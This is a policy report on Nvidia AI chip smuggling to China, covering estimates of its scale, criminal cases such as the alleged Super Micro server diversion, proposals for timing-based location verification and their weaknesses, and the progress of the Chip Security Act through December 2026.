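The weakest passage concerns Singapore. Grunewald and Fist wrote that exports to Singapore made up 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and that the region was unlikely to need so many chips. Their endnote cites Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, in which the company said that customers used Singapore for billing and that shipments there came to less than 2 percent of revenue. The 18 percent figure therefore measures billing, and can't show that surplus chips arrived in Singapore and then left for China. The 2 percent figure doesn't rule out smuggling either, because a company billed in Singapore could take delivery in Malaysia.

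Nvidia had long played down the problem. It told reporters that it insisted on customers and partners following the export rules, and that illicit trade would burden its business. Tom's Hardware quoted the company as saying "there is no evidence of chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as Huang's first acknowledgement that chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

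The admission confirms that chips are smuggled but not how many. Senators pressed Huang for the number that went to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting them, but got no clear answer, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations.

### The criminal cases

The largest prosecution concerns servers that Super Micro Computer, an American company, builds around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with scheming to divert at least $2.5 billion worth of the servers (Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Liaw co-founded Super Micro, Chang ran its Taiwan office and Sun was a broker. According to the indictment, a buyer in Southeast Asia passed most of the servers on to China.

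Prosecutors also allege that the group deceived inspectors. According to the indictment, the 2,107 servers that Super Micro's compliance staff counted in August 2025 were non-working dummies, and the real machines had already gone to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a December 2025 recording in which Sun and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. The 2023 plan for random inspections had left the problem of such swaps largely unsolved.

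| Case | What prosecutors allege | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, New York | At least $2.5 billion of servers diverted | Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Plea deal |
| Singapore | False statements about where $390 million of servers were going | Three people charged with fraud in early 2025 |
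| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers exported illegally, 74 of which entered China | Nine people charged in August 2026 |

Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant in the case. Sun's plea establishes that Sun took part in the crimes, but prosecutors still have to prove the case against Liaw, who is due in court in May 2027.

The Taiwan case involves fewer chips, about 600 if each of the 74 servers held eight. However, prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Nvidia employee charged in Taiwan over alleged illegal AI chip exports* (2026) reported that the servers allegedly travelled through Japan and Indonesia.

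Other American cases are smaller and cruder. In Tampa, prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal, bought chips for China. In Houston, they say, people at a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with an invented brand, SANDKYAN. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants across five American cases. Some have pleaded guilty, and in one case a judge excluded key evidence.

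### Why the cases can't confirm the estimate

Epoch AI added up the public allegations for 2024 and 2025 and got about 157,000 chips. The total is close to Grunewald and Fist's median of 140,000 for 2024 only by coincidence. Super Micro accounts for roughly 80,000 of the chips and Megaspeed for another 50,000, and much of that trade took place in 2025. All the other cases together come to fewer than 30,000 chips, which would be only about a fifth of the median even if they had all happened in 2024.

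The two largest figures are also uncertain. The Super Micro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, though prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth arrived there. The Megaspeed figure comes from Bloomberg, which reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs and that Nvidia's staff could account for about 86,000. Some of the missing 50,000 may be in a warehouse or another data centre, so Epoch AI allowed for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

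Estimating a national total from known cases requires guessing what share of smuggling the authorities and reporters discover. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, and a range of 10 to 80 percent. Dividing 157,000 chips by the low and high ends of that range, without adjusting for false allegations, gives totals of about 1.6 million and 196,000. More prosecutions would raise the count of known cases, but could reflect either more smuggling or better detection.

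Epoch AI's full model put smuggling in 2024 at 169,000 chips, with a range from 66,000 to 440,000. This gives the CNAS figure only partly independent support, because half of the method uses the CNAS vendor and sales ranges, and both Grunewald and Fist commented on the work. The other half, which starts from the alleged diversions, is more independent but relies on a guess at the detection rate.

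Trade statistics are a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian shell-company case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 64,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and customs totals don't show what the servers contained. But this evidence doesn't depend on what smugglers told reporters, and any chips smuggled by other routes would add to the total. The gap suggests that 10,000 chips is too low an estimate for 2024, but it doesn't help much in deciding between 50,000 and 300,000.

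C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, also found diverted chips in six months of government records. It thought its count was almost certainly too low.

### The recommendations and what followed

Besides location verification for chips, Grunewald and Fist made five other proposals. They wanted Nvidia and its distributors to investigate buyers more thoroughly, require resellers to do the same, and report their methods to BIS. Under current law, an exporter commits a crime only by wilfully breaking the rules. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so, which gives companies a reason not to ask where their chips end up.

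The Megaspeed case shows that such checks also have to cover sales by Nvidia's customers. McGuire wrote that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. According to Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026), American officials were pointing to gaps in Nvidia's checks by October 2026. On 30 November Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board.

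The second proposal was a narrower version of the 2023 chip registry. Anyone who moved or transferred more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months would have to send BIS the chips' serial numbers and the new owner's name and address. BIS could do this under its existing powers, and the paper includes draft text for the regulation. The threshold spares small traders paperwork, but a shell company buying 200 chips a year, spread evenly, would stay below it. A register like this would have helped with Megaspeed. In December 2026 McGuire was still urging investigators to establish how many chips had gone to which data centres in Southeast Asia.

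Grunewald and Fist also wanted the intelligence agencies to map smuggling networks and pass leads to BIS. The bureau already had a unit for handling intelligence, but that unit mainly reviewed licence applications, and smugglers who bought chips through countries where exports needed no licence never had to apply.

Another proposal was to pay informants between 10 and 30 percent of any resulting penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, does. The commission had paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion since its programme began. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar scheme for export controls. Grunewald and Fist would also let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Rewards look well suited to chip smuggling, because a scheme like the one alleged at Super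 Micro requires many people to know about it. Of the bills that McGuire expected Congress to pass by the end of 2026, one would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months and another would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

The last proposal was to give BIS more money. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, of which about $55 million went on enforcement, and the White House had asked for $313 million for 2026. Grunewald and Fist calculated that the increase would pay for itself if BIS collected fines on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, which implies about $58,000 a chip. Those fines would be difficult to collect because, by their own account, most violations happen abroad, where BIS has much less power to enforce payment.

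They had also briefly mentioned that BIS could extend its restrictions to countries that smugglers commonly use. In March 2025 American officials asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, its trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The same rule barred China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy. The rule would have covered sales to Megaspeed, but it leaves out Japan, one of the countries on the alleged route in the Taiwan case.

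## 2024 to December 2026: checking where a chip is

A licence controls where an exporter sends a chip, but BIS also needs a way to find out whether the chip stayed there. Since 2024 analysts at IAPS, CNAS and IFP have argued for location verification, a check that a chip is where its owner says, or at least not in a forbidden country. The chip responds to a message sent over the internet, and the response time limits how far the chip can be from the sender. Nvidia now has software that can indicate which country its chips are in. A bill that Congress was close to passing in December 2026 would make location checks one of several permitted ways to guard exported chips against diversion.

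Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out the method in IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They advised against relying on GPS, because data-centre walls can block the signal and researchers had faked it with about $200 of equipment. Methods that use a chip's internet address or nearby phone masts are also easy to fool. Timing is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

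### Timing a reply

The check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, which sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends the result back. The server confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, a computer closer to the server can't prepare the answer in advance and would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the signature.

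Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

The time the chip spends signing counts as travel time, so an extra millisecond of computing adds 100 km to the result.

Brass and Aarne gave an example using real measurements between data centres. A Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. China's nearest territory, a corner of Jilin province beside Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km away. The chip therefore can't be in China. (It could in theory be in North Korea, but Brass and Aarne thought that country's internet connections were too poor for such a fast reply.)

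If the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip to Osaka takes 48.48 milliseconds, which gives a maximum distance of 4,848 km. The true distance is only about 1,360 km, and the rest of the delay comes from indirect routes and waiting at junctions. A circle of 4,848 km around Osaka includes all of Japan and most of China. The check can't show where in that circle the chip is, so it can't rule out China, which gives BIS a reason to investigate.

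### Slow replies and false alarms

The buyer in Shanghai can't make a reply arrive early, and delaying it would make the chip look more suspicious. Adding 10 milliseconds, for example, would raise the maximum distance from 4,848 km to 5,848 km. Routing the reply through another country also adds delay. Even over a perfectly straight fibre, a reply from Shanghai would take 13.6 milliseconds, and the Osaka server can rule out China only if the reply takes less than about 9.6.

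The same limit creates false alarms, because a chip that is where it should be also fails if its connection is slow. The Tokyo chip in the example passes with less than 0.3 milliseconds to spare, so a little network congestion would make it fail. Brass and Aarne deliberately left Tokyo without a landmark server. With one there, the chip would have nearly 11 milliseconds to respond.

Location is harder to verify in other places. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk could confirm that a chip was outside Russia only if the chip replied within about a millisecond. Some routes are also far slower than their length would suggest. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. A 356-millisecond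 reply gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

An unsigned memo, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS paper and on interviews with seven computer scientists. It recommends taking about 20 measurements in a row, using the fastest, and flagging a chip only if it keeps failing over hours or days. This should remove many false alarms caused by temporary congestion, while still flagging chips that are too far away. It won't help an owner whose connection is always slow, so the servers have to be close to the data centres they check.

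The memo also suggests estimating distances from the delays that landmarks usually measure between one another, which are longer than the theoretical minimum. That would clear more chips that are where they should be, but it would make cheating easier. A smuggler could lease dark fibre, a private cable that avoids ordinary internet traffic, and send replies faster than the estimate assumes. Dark fibre wouldn't fool the basic formula, which already assumes the minimum delay.

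Radio or laser links could defeat the formula, because light travels through air at about 300 km per millisecond. Over a perfectly straight link, a reply from Shanghai could reach Osaka in about 9.1 milliseconds, and the formula would wrongly clear the chip. Converting the signal to and from fibre would probably add enough delay to cancel that narrow advantage. A server could instead base its limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, but it could then place a chip that really is in Tokyo only within 1,400 km, which wouldn't rule out Shanghai. The IAPS paper estimates that such a strict limit might fail to clear nearby chips more than half the time.

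When a system combines several landmarks to estimate exactly where a chip is, an attacker can shift the estimated position by delaying some replies more than others. Brass and Aarne cited an experiment in which attackers moved it by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. Checking only that a chip is outside China avoids this problem, because each server's maximum distance is calculated separately and added delay can only increase it.

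Brass and Aarne expected a few dozen landmarks to cover the world, at a total cost of less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The top of that range is slightly more than the 2023 inspection plan would have cost, but the servers could check every connected chip repeatedly. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s using servers rented from Google, so the government might not need to install its own.

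### Easier exports for chips with security features

The Diffusion Framework had already made location checks a condition for exports. To become a national validated end user, a company had to be able to verify that its chips had not left the country they were sent to, and BIS named delay-based checks as one possible method. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga, a technology fellow at IFP, proposed extending the principle to small orders. Burga wrote the proposal alone, but had also written a CNAS paper on securing the chip supply chain with Fist and Vivek Chilukuri in December 2024.

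Burga proposed cutting the Framework's limit on small orders from about 1,700 H100s a year per company to about 200 in countries where diversion seemed more likely, including India, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers there could still get about 1,700 if BIS had certified that model of chip as secure. For certification, a chipmaker would have to show either that its chips could prove they had not moved to a forbidden country or that they would become much less useful there. It would also have to show that these features were hard to remove or that tampering would be obvious.

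As written, the proposal would have tightened the rules for ordinary chips and left them unchanged for secure ones. The lower limit would not have stopped a rich smuggler by itself. Importing 51,000 chips a year would have taken 255 shell companies instead of 30, but Burga says a shell company costs only a few thousand dollars, and the chips would have been worth nearly $1.3 billion at about $25,000 each. The certificate mattered more because it would have given Nvidia a commercial reason to build in security features. Burga pointed to a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from export rules if companies encrypted it well enough. The big American cloud companies now advertise storage that meets that standard.

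BIS dropped the Framework in May 2025, including the exemption Burga wanted to amend, but proposals for location verification continued. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Burga said location checks would let the United States sell more chips to "semi-trusted" countries while making sure the chips didn't go on to adversaries. Grunewald and Fist recommended location verification in their CNAS report that June. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore it.

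Burga did not think these features would make it safe to sell restricted chips to China or Russia, because a government with enough resources might defeat them.

### Stolen keys and silent chips

The method depends on keeping each chip's key secret. Anyone who extracted the key could install it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would then respond in place of a chip in China. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, which at least makes it much harder than swapping serial-number stickers.

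In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics rather than by a secret key, which could be stolen. Their method recognised previously measured chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A full system would have to tell millions of chips apart, even as they age. It would also have to take each fingerprint very quickly or in a predictable time, because an unexplained delay of one millisecond could mean the chip is 100 km farther away.

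Keeping the chips off the internet is much easier for smugglers. Burga answers that a chip that stops replying is itself a warning. But chips also stop replying when they break, sit in storage or lose their connection, which weakens the warning. At the 5 percent failure rate that Fist and Grunewald assumed in 2023, about 50,000 of every million chips would break and stop replying each year. If 2,000 chips at one new data centre stopped replying in the same week, that would stand out, but a few dozen might not.

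Location checks detect smuggling only after the chips have gone. A monthly check might have exposed the Malaysian shell company that sent about 2,400 H100s to China, but probably too late to recover them. It could still have stopped the company or its broker from buying more.

A location check also cannot identify who is using a chip. Chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre will pass every location check. According to the unsigned memo, this kind of use is outside the scope of location verification and needs separate controls.

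### Privacy and the fear of a kill switch

Critics have compared location verification to the Clipper Chip, an American proposal from the 1990s that would have let the government read encrypted communications. The comparison is poor if it implies that officials could read a customer's data. Burga told AI Frontiers that a timing check reveals roughly where a chip is, but nothing about what it is doing.

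The worry about remote control is harder to dismiss. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company replied that they had no kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia fears that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips will buy from someone else. Location verification does not require a way to switch a chip off. Burga distinguishes it from geofencing, which limits or disables a chip outside an approved area and could give hackers a new way to attack the chip.

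But some supporters of location checks have also considered geofencing. Brass and Aarne discussed disabling chips whose location nobody could verify, the memo suggests slowing them down, and Burga's proposal would have let chips qualify for higher export limits if their makers could revoke the chips' operating licences. A foreign customer could reasonably accept the location check and still worry about what a later firmware update might add.

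### Nvidia's software and the industry's objections

Nvidia already has much of the necessary technology. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, thought adding the checks would take little work because the chips already have the hardware. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked Congress to study the technology's feasibility before requiring it. In March 2026 the association called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

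In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

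In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could carry out the tracking measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster co-sponsors the bill that would require the measures, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Still, his account is consistent with what Petrie said about the hardware and what Nvidia had already announced.

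On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (specialised companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track chips for American government audits. The requirement appears to cover companies like Megaspeed. How well the requirement works will depend on whether a customer can switch the software off or falsify its reports without Nvidia noticing.

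### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and Foster and three other representatives from both parties introduced a House version six days later. The bill would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days. The House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) also adopted Burga's point that better security could justify more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

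The House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the bill and approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The new version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, and lets it choose among several kinds:

- regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all its chips
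- location checks using a landmark server
- any other method that Commerce decides can reliably detect diversion

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031.

The bill would therefore no longer guarantee that any chip's location is checked. The statements make some sense for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres and has a lot to lose by lying. Audits are a weaker substitute, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice, so smugglers could prepare for them.

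In June, Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The March text required a rule under which companies had to report to BIS whenever they could not confirm that a chip was still outside a forbidden country. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga 2026) provides only that the rule "may include" this duty. If Commerce left it out, no one would have to tell BIS when a chip stopped responding, and the location check would lose most of its value.

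Huizenga's amendment allows Commerce to keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, much like the registry that Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023. It does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to chips, and Commerce could waive the amendment's requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage. The amendment exempts chips inside the United States, and apparently would also exempt chips already abroad unless someone moved them to another country or transferred them again.

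The Act is one of three export-control measures that lawmakers want in the final defence bill. Beijing objected to the plan in July, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures.

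Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, so it was unclear whether reporting a failed check would be compulsory. If the bill becomes law that month and keeps the committee's deadlines, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first security mechanisms and could take until about the end of 2030 to require stronger ones.
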